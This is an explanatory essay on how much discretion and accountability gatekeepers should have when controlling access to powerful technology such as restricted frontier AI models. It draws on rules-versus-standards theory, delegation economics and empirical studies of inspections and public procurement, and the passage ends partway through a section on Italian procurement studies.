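# Gatekeepers and Rule-Bound Gates: Discretion and Accountability in Controlling Access to Powerful Technology

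## What an access gate is and two ways to run one

An access gate, or gate, is a point at which someone needs permission to build, release or use a technology. The gatekeeper is the person, agency or company that grants or refuses that permission. A regulator that licenses nuclear reactors is a gatekeeper, and so is an artificial intelligence (AI) company that lets only chosen customers use its strongest model. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long argued over how much freedom gatekeepers should have and who should be able to correct them. The argument now extends to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

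### One request at two gates

Suppose a twelve-person company tests hospital computer networks for weaknesses, with the hospitals' consent. It wants to use an AI model that the developer withholds from the public because the model is too good at breaking into computers. Real organisations faced this situation in 2026. In April, the AI developer Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a "handpicked group" of technology and security companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

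At a gate run on discretion, an official decides who gets access by weighing whatever seems relevant. Suppose a company writes to the official and explains what it does. The official reads the letter, perhaps calls a former colleague who knows the trade, and five weeks later replies, "Not at present." The company cannot tell whether the official doubted its security, thought it too small to bother with, or never finished reading the file. A rival of the same size, doing the same work, gets in. The official has broken no rule, because there are no rules for these decisions. But the same discretion lets the official admit the company within an hour if attackers hit a hospital on a Friday night, or turn away an applicant whose papers are perfect but whose new owner is alarming.

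Now suppose the gatekeeper has published what an applicant needs: verified identities for all staff who will use the model, written consent from every client, session logs kept for a year, and two years of trading. The official must decide within twenty working days and give reasons in writing. A refused applicant can appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the decision and can reverse it. The company has traded for eighteen months, so the official refuses it, citing the two-year criterion. On appeal, the company argues that its founders did the same work elsewhere for a decade. The reviewer upholds the refusal because the criterion concerns the firm's age, not its founders' experience.

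So the company loses at this gate too, though on its merits it arguably should have won. But it knows why. It can reapply in six months, check whether the rival was two years old, and use its own case as evidence that the criterion is a bad one. Once it meets the criteria, even an official who dislikes it has to admit it. The gate is rule-bound because its published criteria decide most cases and bind the gatekeeper as well as the applicant.

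Not everyone called a gatekeeper controls a gate of this kind. In finance, the word covers auditors and law firms that vouch for other companies. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) extends it to those who check whether a company complies with AI law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act uses it for very large online platforms that the European Commission has designated.

### How tightly the criteria bind

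"Two years of trading" is a rule, a criterion whose content is fixed before the case arises. If the gatekeeper had asked for a "trustworthy" applicant, that would have been a standard, a criterion whose content someone works out when applying it. The legal economist Louis Kaplow makes the same distinction in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), based on whether a law gets its content before people act or afterwards. He treats the law's complexity as a separate question. A rule can run to forty pages, with a different trading period for each type of firm, and a standard can be a single word. Some of the crudeness that people blame on rules therefore comes from those rules being short.

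Discretion is the range of decisions a gatekeeper may make on the same facts without breaking a rule. It is wide if officials given the same file could lawfully admit the company, refuse it or admit it on conditions. Officials have no discretion if the rules allow only one decision. Lawmakers can limit the choices an agency may make, such as whether to grant a licence, and also its grounds for choosing, a distinction that *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* includes in its definition. For example, an official might be free to admit or refuse the security company, but not to refuse it because its founder once criticised the minister.

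Lawyers also use "discretion" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several senses of the word, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his examples. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has to judge who they are, while one ordered to pick any five men has far more freedom because he has no criterion to apply. An umpire at second base applies a definite rule, whether the runner or the ball arrived first, but his ruling stands even when he gets it wrong.

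The umpire has almost no discretion over what counts as reaching the base, but his call can still be final. Whether it is final depends on who can correct him, not on the criterion. Major-league teams can now challenge such calls on video, and allowing this did not require changing the rule about reaching the base.

### Whether the gatekeeper must answer for the decision

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can correct it or impose a consequence. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

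Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequence can be something other than punishment, such as having the decision blocked or amended, and it can come from outside the forum. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations may therefore meet the requirement if parliament then pressures the agency.

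This excludes many practices that people call accountability. If the gatekeeper published the name of every firm it admitted, the security company would learn that its rival got in but would still have nobody to ask why. Bovens counts such openness as a prerequisite of accountability, not a form of it. He also distinguishes consultation from accountability. Firms invited to comment on draft criteria have a say before the decision, whereas accountability concerns what the gatekeeper has already done.

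Good records do not settle the matter either. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided, all before acting on a consequential decision. They write that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration," and concede that their proposal yields only answerability.

An official whose superiors punish every harmful approval but never notice a mistaken refusal will learn to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away sick patients. They propose that reviewers judge decision-makers by whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings, rather than by how things turned out. At an access gate, a right of appeal helps because it lets applicants bring wrongful refusals to reviewers, and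 hardly anyone else is in a position to notice them.

### Four combinations

A gate's criteria can bind the gatekeeper tightly or loosely, and in either case the gatekeeper may or may not be accountable for the result. The security company could therefore face any of four kinds of gate.

| | Nobody can correct the gatekeeper | Someone can correct the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Loose criteria | An official admits firms that seem trustworthy and gives no reasons | An official admits firms that seem trustworthy, but a tribunal can hear the request afresh and substitute its own decision |
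| Tight criteria | An online form rejects every firm under two years old, and nobody reads complaints | An official applies the published two-year rule and gives reasons, and a reviewer can reverse mistakes |

In the 1960s, the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis objected to officials such as police, prosecutors and parole boards making decisions under loose criteria with no correction. He asked whether refusing a prisoner parole without giving reasons could be either good justice or good rehabilitation. Remington, in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), a review of Davis's book of the same name, thought the answer was plainly no. Davis wanted legislators and agencies to confine, structure and check discretion, not abolish it. Confining and structuring concern the criteria, while checking means that somebody else looks at the decision.

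It is easy to make a rigid rule that nobody can challenge by keeping it secret. In June 2026 a US executive order told three agencies to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). If the agencies fix that threshold in advance, it is a rule, possibly a very exact one, but a firm that cannot read it cannot show that an official misapplied it. The order describes a voluntary scheme, which makes this a milder example, but the problem is the same.

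The opposite corner is a broad power whose use somebody can review. The US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company sued. The designation rested on a broad judgement about security, but a judge could examine it. Whether such a gate counts as fully reviewed depends on how closely the judge examines the decision. A court that considers only whether the official was irrational leaves most of the decision to the official, whereas a tribunal that rehears the whole request makes the decision itself.

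Critics of current AI access arrangements tend to ask for the remaining combination, tight criteria and a gatekeeper who must answer for applying them. Louise Marie Hurel, for example, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and "with what recourse" for those who are excluded, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Publishing the criteria would not by itself give those people recourse.

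The two questions are logically separate, but in practice the answer to one affects the other, because a reviewer needs something to compare the decision with. A reviewer can check the two-year rule by looking up a date. Checking whether someone is "trustworthy" means either repeating the whole judgement, which takes time and expertise, or deferring to the official, which makes the appeal close to a formality. Keeping a gatekeeper answerable under looser criteria therefore requires a reviewer who can decide the case again.

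### Development, release and use

A gate can control who may develop a technology, when its maker may release it, or who may use it. The security company encountered a gate on use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiered gates on use. Anonymous users could have deliberately limited models for learning, registered and identified users could have more capable ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models.

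Permission to use a model is usually partial. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access by which parts of a model someone can reach, what they may do with those parts, and which group they belong to. The security company might be allowed to ask questions of a model with fewer safeguards, but not to retrain it or copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. OpenAI has run a scheme roughly like this, giving security researchers it had vetted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. This is a restricted access programme, in which a company gives a powerful model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users it has approved.

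A release gate comes earlier. The June executive order provided for one, under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. A development gate comes earlier still and requires permission to train the model or build the reactor.

The differences matter because some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. A gatekeeper who admits the wrong firm to a model running on the developer's own computers can close the account. Kembery and colleagues point out that a developer cannot retract a model once it is downloadable. An appeal can reverse a wrongful refusal, though late and with some loss, but it cannot recover weights that are already on thousands of machines. That is a reason to judge the two kinds of access separately, and to be stricter about releasing weights than about letting one more firm send queries.

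The boundaries between types of gate can also break down under pressure, so that a gate on use becomes a gate on release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The order restricted only who could use the models, but RUSI recounts that Anthropic temporarily suspended both for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying.

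### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Developers had held models back before; OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. By 2026, they were holding back models that security firms used in their work. Axios observed that a security firm's edge had for decades come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now came from access to models as well. A firm that was refused access could therefore lose its business.

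The US government then began helping to decide who got access. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In July, CNBC's sources said officials were deciding which companies could have the newest models, although a White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The rules for reviewing models were still secret in September, and only big companies had read them, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

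## How much discretion to give the decision-maker

Whoever sets up a gate, whether a legislature or the board of an AI company, has to choose how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to the gatekeeper. Economists have studied versions of this choice since at least the 1940s, usually for courts, central banks or company divisions. Their results also apply to access gates, but do not all support the same amount of discretion.

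### What it costs to write a rule and to apply a standard

Before writing the two-year trading rule, someone has to find out how often young firms misuse access and whether another test would sort applicants better. A standard that asks for "trustworthy" applicants can be written without that research. Kaplow builds his analysis on this difference. Rules usually take more work to create because their content has to be settled in advance. Applying a standard takes more work than applying a rule, because applicants have to guess how officials will interpret a word like "trustworthy", and officials have to decide what it means in each case.

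Suppose a rule costs $500,000 more to write than a standard, but each application costs $2,000 more to handle under the standard, counting both the applicant's legal fees and the official's time. The total costs are equal at 250 applications ($500,000 ÷ $2,000), and the rule is cheaper after that.

A company that receives 5,000 requests a year for a restricted model reaches 250 cases in under three weeks, while a government that examines five new models a year takes fifty years. On cost alone, then, a gate on use should be governed by rules and a gate on release by a standard. The rule also has to last long enough to pay for itself. If its drafters expect to rewrite it every two years, it needs 125 cases a year, and a numerical threshold for AI models may go out of date sooner than that.

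The calculation so far assumes that rules and standards produce equally good decisions. Suppose instead that the two-year rule produces one more wrong decision per twenty applications than a careful official would, and that each mistake costs $10,000. The extra mistakes cost an average of $500 per application, which cuts the saving to $1,500 and raises the break-even point to about 333 applications. If the rule produces one more wrong decision per five applications, the mistakes cancel the whole saving and the rule never pays for itself.

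Mistakes at a release gate can cost far more than drafting a rule. If a bad release would do $100 million of damage, a rule that lowered the chance of one by a percentage point would save $1 million per release on average, enough to cover the cost of drafting it the first time it was used. Having few cases is therefore a weak argument against a release rule. A better argument is that nobody may yet know enough to write one that reduces mistakes.

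Kaplow also considers what people do before they apply. A firm that can easily find out what the gatekeeper wants can keep the logs, get the written consents, and wait out the two years. A firm told to be "trustworthy" may buy the wrong safeguards, pay a lawyer to guess, or not apply at all. People therefore tend to comply more closely with rules than with standards whose content is decided only after they act.

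A standard can become more exact with use. If the gatekeeper publishes the reasons for its first decisions and follows them in later ones, those decisions start to work like rules, and the effort of writing rules goes into real cases instead of imagined ones. Applicants do not benefit from this if the decisions stay secret.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should write very few rules specific to AI. Legislatures lack the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need, he says, and end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized." Cumbersome procedures then make the rules hard to update, so agencies turn to informal guidance that is harder to challenge. He prefers the general law on fraud, injury and contract, which courts apply as cases arise. In Kaplow's terms, this is largely a preference for standards. It works well when a court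 can stop or remedy the harm, but less well when thousands of people have already downloaded a model's weights.

### Why a well-meaning official may break a promise

Another argument for binding the gatekeeper, which doesn't depend on drafting costs or bad motives, comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). Before then, Fischer (1988) notes in a review of monetary policy, discretion seemed to have an inherent advantage because an official who had it could always adopt any good policy that a rule would prescribe.

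Kydland and Prescott showed where this reasoning fails. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain, but would build costly flood defences if people lived there. It announces that it will not build them. People who understand the government's aims ignore the announcement, because once the houses are up, protecting them will be the best thing to do. So they build, and the government builds the dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the expense of protecting them.

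The problem also arises with promises of rewards. Once an inventor has made something useful, it is efficient to let everyone copy it. But if inventors expected governments to do that, fewer would invent anything, so governments commit to patents in advance.

An access gate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a firm could spend $300,000 on a security upgrade worth $600,000 to the hospitals it works for. Access to a restricted model is worth $500,000 to the firm. Even with the upgrade, admitting the firm creates a risk to the public that an official puts at $550,000. If the official promises access in return for the upgrade and keeps the promise, society gains $250,000 ($600,000 + $500,000 − $300,000 − $550,000).

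An official with full discretion on the day of the decision chooses after the firm has paid for the upgrade, when the hospitals are already safer whatever the official decides. Admitting the firm at that point would bring a benefit of $500,000 and a risk of $550,000, so an official who cares about everyone equally refuses. A firm that expects this refusal never buys the upgrade, and the gain is zero, even though the official has not been lazy, corrupt or short-sighted.

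The mathematics is short. Write S for social welfare, x for what the applicant does first, and π for what the official decides later. An official with a free hand takes x as given and chooses π so that

∂S/∂π = 0.

An official who commits in advance also counts the effect of the expected decision on the applicant, and chooses π so that

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0.

This is a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period case. The two conditions match only if the applicant's behaviour does not depend on the expected decision, or if a small change in that behaviour would not affect welfare.

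Their best-known example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that picks the best policy each year is always tempted to create a little extra inflation. People expect this, so inflation is higher but unemployment doesn't fall below its natural rate. They also simulated tax credits for investment. Officials repeatedly re-estimated how firms behave and chose the best policy for each estimate. In one simulation, the first two revisions improved results, but the policy they eventually settled on was clearly worse than never changing the credit. In another, each revision made the economy fluctuate more.

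Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's argument against discretion requires little conflict of interest. They found problems with discretion even in a society of identical households, where the reasons for complaint are less obvious than under a greedy despot. They wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil".

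An official's good intentions are therefore not enough to back a promise to applicants. A firm needs some reason to believe that the official will admit it even if refusing looks better when the decision is made. A published criterion and an appeal to someone who can enforce it give the firm that reason. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and suggested a two-year delay before new rules took effect. Two years is a long time in AI, but a gatekeeper could get much of the benefit by applying changed criteria only to firms that have not yet spent money on meeting the old ones.

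The argument is weaker where applicants have nothing to do in advance. If attackers hit a hospital on a Friday night and a security firm asks for emergency access, the firm probably hasn't invested in reliance on a promise, and the official loses little by judging the request afresh. Kydland and Prescott also made an exception for emergencies, though an official who can declare an emergency at will regains most of the discretion that a rule removes. Reputation can also partly substitute for a binding rule. A gatekeeper who handles thousands of applications has a reason to keep its word if later applicants can find out whether it did.

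### A biased gatekeeper who knows more

The official in these examples wants what the public wants, but many gatekeepers have slightly different goals. For instance, a company that sells access to its model earns more by admitting more customers. However, the gatekeeper usually knows more about the applicants than the legislature or board that set up the gate, and under a rigid rule it can't use that knowledge.

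The economist Bengt Holmström set out this problem in 1977. A superior who cannot use payments to correct the decision-maker's incentives commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the better-informed decision-maker picks from it. Holmström considered only unbroken ranges of decisions and proved that a best one exists, but did not work out what it looks like. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved the problem in 1991 for situations where cases are evenly spread and preferences take a particular form. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gave conditions under which an unbroken range is best, and showed that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

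In a numerical example, access runs from 0 (none) to 1 (a model without safeguards). Each applicant has a right level of access, θ, and these levels are spread evenly along the scale. Unlike the legislature, the gatekeeper can see θ, but it wants to grant θ + b, which is b too much. If the gatekeeper grants y, the public loses (y − θ)², so an error twice as large does four times the harm.

The best fixed rule gives every applicant 1/2, which is too much for some and too little for others, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Under full discretion, every applicant gets exactly b too much, so the loss is always b². Full discretion therefore has a lower average loss than the fixed rule when b is below about 0.29.

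The legislature can also let the gatekeeper choose freely up to a ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − b. It stops the gatekeeper whenever θ is above 1 − 2b, because the gatekeeper would then like to grant more than 1 − b. The right levels for those applicants run from 1 − 2b to 1, and their average is 1 − b, the same as the ceiling. So although the ceiling gives them all the same access, it is the best single level for that group, and their average loss is b²/3. The remaining applicants, a share of 1 − 2b, each get b too much and lose b², as they would under full discretion. The average over everyone is

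(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

This holds for b up to 1/2. When b reaches 1/2, the ceiling has fallen to 1/2 and the gatekeeper always wants at least that much, so the ceiling has the same effect as the fixed rule.

| Gatekeeper's bias (b) | Loss under the fixed rule | Loss under full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling | Share of cases the gatekeeper decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
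| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0% |

At b = 0.4, discretion with a ceiling produces a smaller loss than either the rule or full discretion, and full discretion produces almost twice the rule's loss. The ceiling arrangement reduces the rule's loss by only about 10 per cent, because with a gatekeeper this biased the ceiling determines the outcome in four cases out of five. At b = 0.2, the same arrangement reduces the rule's loss by almost two thirds.

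The ceiling leads to visible mistakes. At b = 0.4, an applicant who should have full access gets 0.6, and so does one who should have 0.2. Critics could rightly say that the first applicant would do better if the gatekeeper were free to exceed the ceiling, but the gatekeeper would also use that freedom to give too much to many others.

Companies already use ceilings of this sort. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) observe in *Relational Delegation* that managers can often approve investments up to a certain size but must refer larger ones upwards. Similarly, an official at an access gate might be free to grant queries to a model with fewer safeguards but have to refer any request for its weights. If the official is too cautious, the same reasoning calls for a floor, a minimum level of access that they must grant. A floor would suit an official whose superiors punish harmful approvals but never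 notice mistaken refusals.

### What the delegation model leaves out

Relaxing some of the assumptions doesn't change the conclusions. The loss of b² under full discretion assumes that the gatekeeper can grant more than 1. If 1 is a physical limit, the loss at b = 0.4 falls from 0.160 to 0.117, which is still worse than under the rule. The case for a ceiling also doesn't depend on cases being evenly spread. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), the published version of the 2004 paper, finds that a ceiling is the best arrangement for any smooth distribution when the bias is small.

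The assumption that the legislature keeps its word matters much more. Suppose the ceiling is 0.6, b is 0.4, and the gatekeeper grants an applicant 0.5. The legislature can work out that the right level was 0.1 and will be tempted to cut the grant to match. If it does, later gatekeepers will exaggerate to make up for the cut. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the extreme case in which the superior promises nothing and acts on what the better-informed party tells it. Without any promise, in the example here, the legislature would learn nothing useful from a gatekeeper with a bias of 1/4 or more and would have to give everybody 1/2. Kydland and Prescott's problem therefore applies to the legislature too, which has to bind itself as well as the gatekeeper. Alonso and Matouschek show that a superior who expects to face many such decisions, and cares enough about future ones, can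 sustain a ceiling without a formal commitment.

The model also treats too much and too little access as equally bad. If excess access could lead to a catastrophe, the ceiling should be lower than 1 − b. The legislature also has to know b to set the ceiling, and it may not. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies a superior who is unsure of the agent's preferences and could offer a choice of terms to separate biased agents from unbiased ones. If losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error, the superior does best to offer everyone the same terms.

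Gatekeepers also have to be willing to gather information. In the basic model the official already knows θ, but real officials have to read files and check references, and an official who skips this work can often fall back on a compromise. Ball and Gao (2024) find that it can help to forbid some middling decisions, because this makes deciding without information less attractive. At an access gate, that could mean removing the option of "limited access for now", so that the official has to learn enough to choose between granting and refusing access. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon consider an agent whose effort changes the situation itself. The superior may then restrict discretion to get more effort. Neither complication justifies full discretion, but both can change which decisions a legislature should rule out.

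### When only the firm has the information

At a release gate, the official may know much less than the developer, who has trained the model, run the tests and seen the failures. In that case, giving the official wide discretion may end up giving the decision to the developer.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Each side's effort gives it some chance of learning what every project would bring. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because she expects to do at least as well as by blocking it.

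Suppose an agency has a 10 per cent chance of understanding a model well enough to form its own view, and the developer has a 90 per cent chance. The agency makes its own choice in 10 per cent of cases. In another 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), only the developer understands the model, and the agency approves its proposal. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither understands it and nothing happens. The agency signs every approval, but the developer makes the choice in about eight out of nine of them.

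Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when their superior keeps formal authority. A superior with too many matters to handle learns less about each, and an urgent decision leaves less time to investigate. Splitting authority among several superiors also weakens intervention, especially if they must all agree. These conditions could easily arise at an AI release gate. The US executive order of June 2026, for instance, gave the government at most 30 days to examine a model that its developer might have been testing for months.

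Giving the agency more staff is the obvious remedy, but in the model it can also make the subordinate investigate less. The subordinate looks for good projects because it expects to get its way, so it makes less effort when the superior is more likely to overrule it. A superior can therefore gain from being somewhat overloaded. This worry applies more to a division manager looking for investments than to an AI developer, which has commercial reasons to understand its own AI model whatever the agency does.

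They also find that a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from the superior's does better to withhold facts that would help the superior investigate, since the superior might use them to overrule the subordinate. Developers whose aims differ greatly from a regulator's will not volunteer the most useful test results, so an agency that relies on voluntary disclosure will learn least from the firms it most needs to check.

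An agency that knows less than the applicant can still use its veto to put the burden of proof on the applicant. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's proposals never harm the superior, which is why she approves them so readily. In a footnote, they consider a subordinate whose proposal might be harmful. The superior can then refuse everything until the subordinate produces evidence, which she can verify, that rules out the harmful project. A safety test that the agency can repeat qualifies, but a developer's assurance that its staff found nothing alarming does not.

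They also describe a middle course, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can stop it later, but loses something by doing so. The superior therefore steps in only when the stakes are high, and otherwise leaves the subordinate free. An agency could work like this for a model on the developer's own computers, though not for downloadable weights. It would let the release proceed and order the developer to withdraw the model if something went badly wrong.

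### Why legislatures delegate broadly or narrowly

The economic models assume that a single actor with a clear aim designs the gate. Political scientists study the legislators who actually write the laws, who face opponents and elections and have limited time.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can steer an agency without deciding its cases. Watching an agency continuously is expensive, and punishing it after a bad decision is slow. So legislators write procedures that set out whom the agency must notify, whose comments it must consider, and who has to prove what. These procedures favour the groups that the law's supporters wanted to protect, even after those supporters have left office. US law makes a drug company prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The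 Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress passed it in 1976, largely left the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Both laws gave an agency broad standards to apply, but a lack of evidence would keep a new drug off the market and usually leave a chemical unrestricted.

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared delegation to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. They argued that members of Congress write the details of a law themselves when that is better for them politically, and otherwise leave them to the executive. Congress writes tax law in detail because members care about who pays and have committees that know the subject. Epstein and O'Halloran studied major US laws since the Second World War and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president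 belonged to the other party, and more in complicated policy areas.

Both findings match the delegation model. A hostile president is like a gatekeeper with a larger b, and so calls for a lower ceiling. A complicated subject is like a wider scale of possible right answers. If the scale in the worked example were twice as long, the fixed rule's loss would quadruple to 0.333, while the loss from full discretion at b = 0.4 would stay at 0.160. The biased gatekeeper, who did worse than the rule on the original scale, would then do much better.

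But legislators who distrust an agency may be unable to write a more exact law. *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), by John Huber and Charles Shipan, compares health-care laws across US states and labour laws across parliamentary democracies, using the length of laws as a measure of how tightly they bind. In the states, political conflict led to longer, more detailed laws mainly where the legislature had the capacity to write them. Legislators also needed less detail where they could rein in an agency by other means, such as by vetoing its regulations. A law that tells an agency to require "adequate safeguards" for frontier models may therefore come from legislators who trust the agency, expect to correct it later, or lack staff who could write anything more precise.

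## What happens when discretion is widened or narrowed

In the delegation model, discretion helps when officials know a lot and want roughly what the public wants. Economists have tested how well real officials meet those conditions, mainly by studying government factory inspections and government purchases of goods, services and building works.

### When inspectors lose the choice of whom to visit

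Factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, must keep their emissions below numerical limits, and the state's pollution regulator has to inspect each one a minimum number of times a year. It had too few inspectors to do this, so officials chose which factories to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happened when officials lost part of that choice. They randomly divided 960 factories into two equal groups. The regulator inspected one group as before and made about twice as many inspections in the other, but had to assign the extra ones at random. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each factory in the second group got a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, which makes about three a year.

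The extra inspections achieved little. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that about 61 per cent of pollution readings were within the limits at factories without extra scrutiny, and that the added inspections raised this share by less than four percentage points. The share of readings below five or ten times the limit hardly changed, so the worst polluters apparently carried on much as before. The random visits had found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves.

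Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator chooses which factories to inspect. When officials choose, half the factories get fewer than one inspection a year, while those officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. In the model's simulations, inspections that officials chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model because the experiment did not directly compare equal numbers of chosen and random inspections.

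The regulator had poor information about pollution, but it knew more than its files showed. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured pollution themselves and did not share the readings with the regulator. Over the following year, comparison factories polluting at more than five times the limit each got about 0.67 more inspections than factories within the limit, against an average of 1.4 inspections a year. The gap remains after accounting for the regulator's own recent readings, so inspectors seem to have acted on other information, perhaps what they had seen or heard.

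In the researchers' simulations, the less the regulator knew, the more it gained by concentrating its visits on the few factories that looked dirtiest rather than spreading them evenly. With better information, it also gained by visiting moderately dirty factories, since some of them could clean up cheaply.

About 18 per cent of the factories did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the two groups lost similar numbers. A bigger limitation is that discretion was compared only with random selection. A rule such as "visit every factory whose last reading was more than twice the limit" would use some of the regulator's information, but nobody tested one. The emission limits also stayed fixed throughout, so officials could choose which factories to inspect but not what counted as a violation.

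### Why contracts pile up below a threshold

Public purchasing provides far more cases. In many countries, a contract's estimated value determines how freely an official may choose the supplier. Below a threshold, the official can invite a few firms to bid, but above it must hold an open competition or follow a longer procedure. Researchers can compare contracts just below and just above the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If a €299,000 contract differs from a €301,000 one only in its procedure, any difference in the results must come from the procedure.

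The buyer usually estimates the contract's value, so an official who wants to avoid an open competition can put down €299,000 for a job that would otherwise have come to €305,000. Contracts then pile up just below the threshold and thin out just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

Bunching below a threshold can make discretion appear to reduce delays even when it has no effect on them. Suppose that 100 contracts would naturally fall just below the threshold, where officials have discretion, and 100 just above it. On each side, half the contracts go to suppliers the buyer already trusts, who finish late 10 per cent of the time, and half go to unfamiliar suppliers, who finish late 30 per cent of the time. Officials then lower the estimated values of the trusted suppliers' 50 contracts above the threshold to bring them below it. There are now 150 contracts below the threshold, of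 which 25 are late (17 per cent), and 50 above it, of which 15 are late (30 per cent). In a simple comparison, discretion would appear to cut delays by almost half. If officials had instead moved contracts they intended for a friend's incompetent firm, discretion would have appeared harmful.

Researchers measure bunching by fitting a smooth curve to the number of contracts at values further from the threshold, then counting how many contracts near the threshold exceed that curve. Colombia suits this method because each public body's threshold depends on its budget and moves every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied about 512,000 Colombian purchases made between 2015 and 2026. They found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the threshold for the simplest procedure. This excess made up 86 per cent of all purchases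 in the last 5 per cent below the threshold. At the higher threshold, beyond which an open tender is the default, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63 per cent.

Officials' liking for round numbers could also cause spikes, so the researchers looked for spikes at the previous year's threshold and at the higher threshold for consulting contracts, which go through the same kind of contest whatever they cost. They found none at either. Based on other purchases that the thresholds don't apply to, they estimated that about a tenth of the spike comes from officials using the threshold as a convenient figure.

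Trimming slightly larger purchases accounted for only part of the excess. At the lower threshold, the shortfall in purchases between the threshold and one and a half times its value equalled only 31 per cent of the excess below the threshold. Some officials may have split large purchases, though the researchers' test for splitting explained little of the excess. Others may have moved purchases from a different procedure.

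Researchers have dealt with bunching by leaving out the contracts where it occurs, by studying what happens when a law moves the threshold, or by estimating how the manipulated contracts turned out. These methods produce findings about different contracts, which is one reason studies of the same country can seem to disagree.

### Three answers from Italy

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2015) compared Italian public works on either side of a threshold. Above it, buyers almost always had to hold an open auction, while below it they could more easily choose which firms to invite. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly from the same buyer. The observable results did not get worse, and this held after accounting for regional differences in corruption, social capital and court efficiency.

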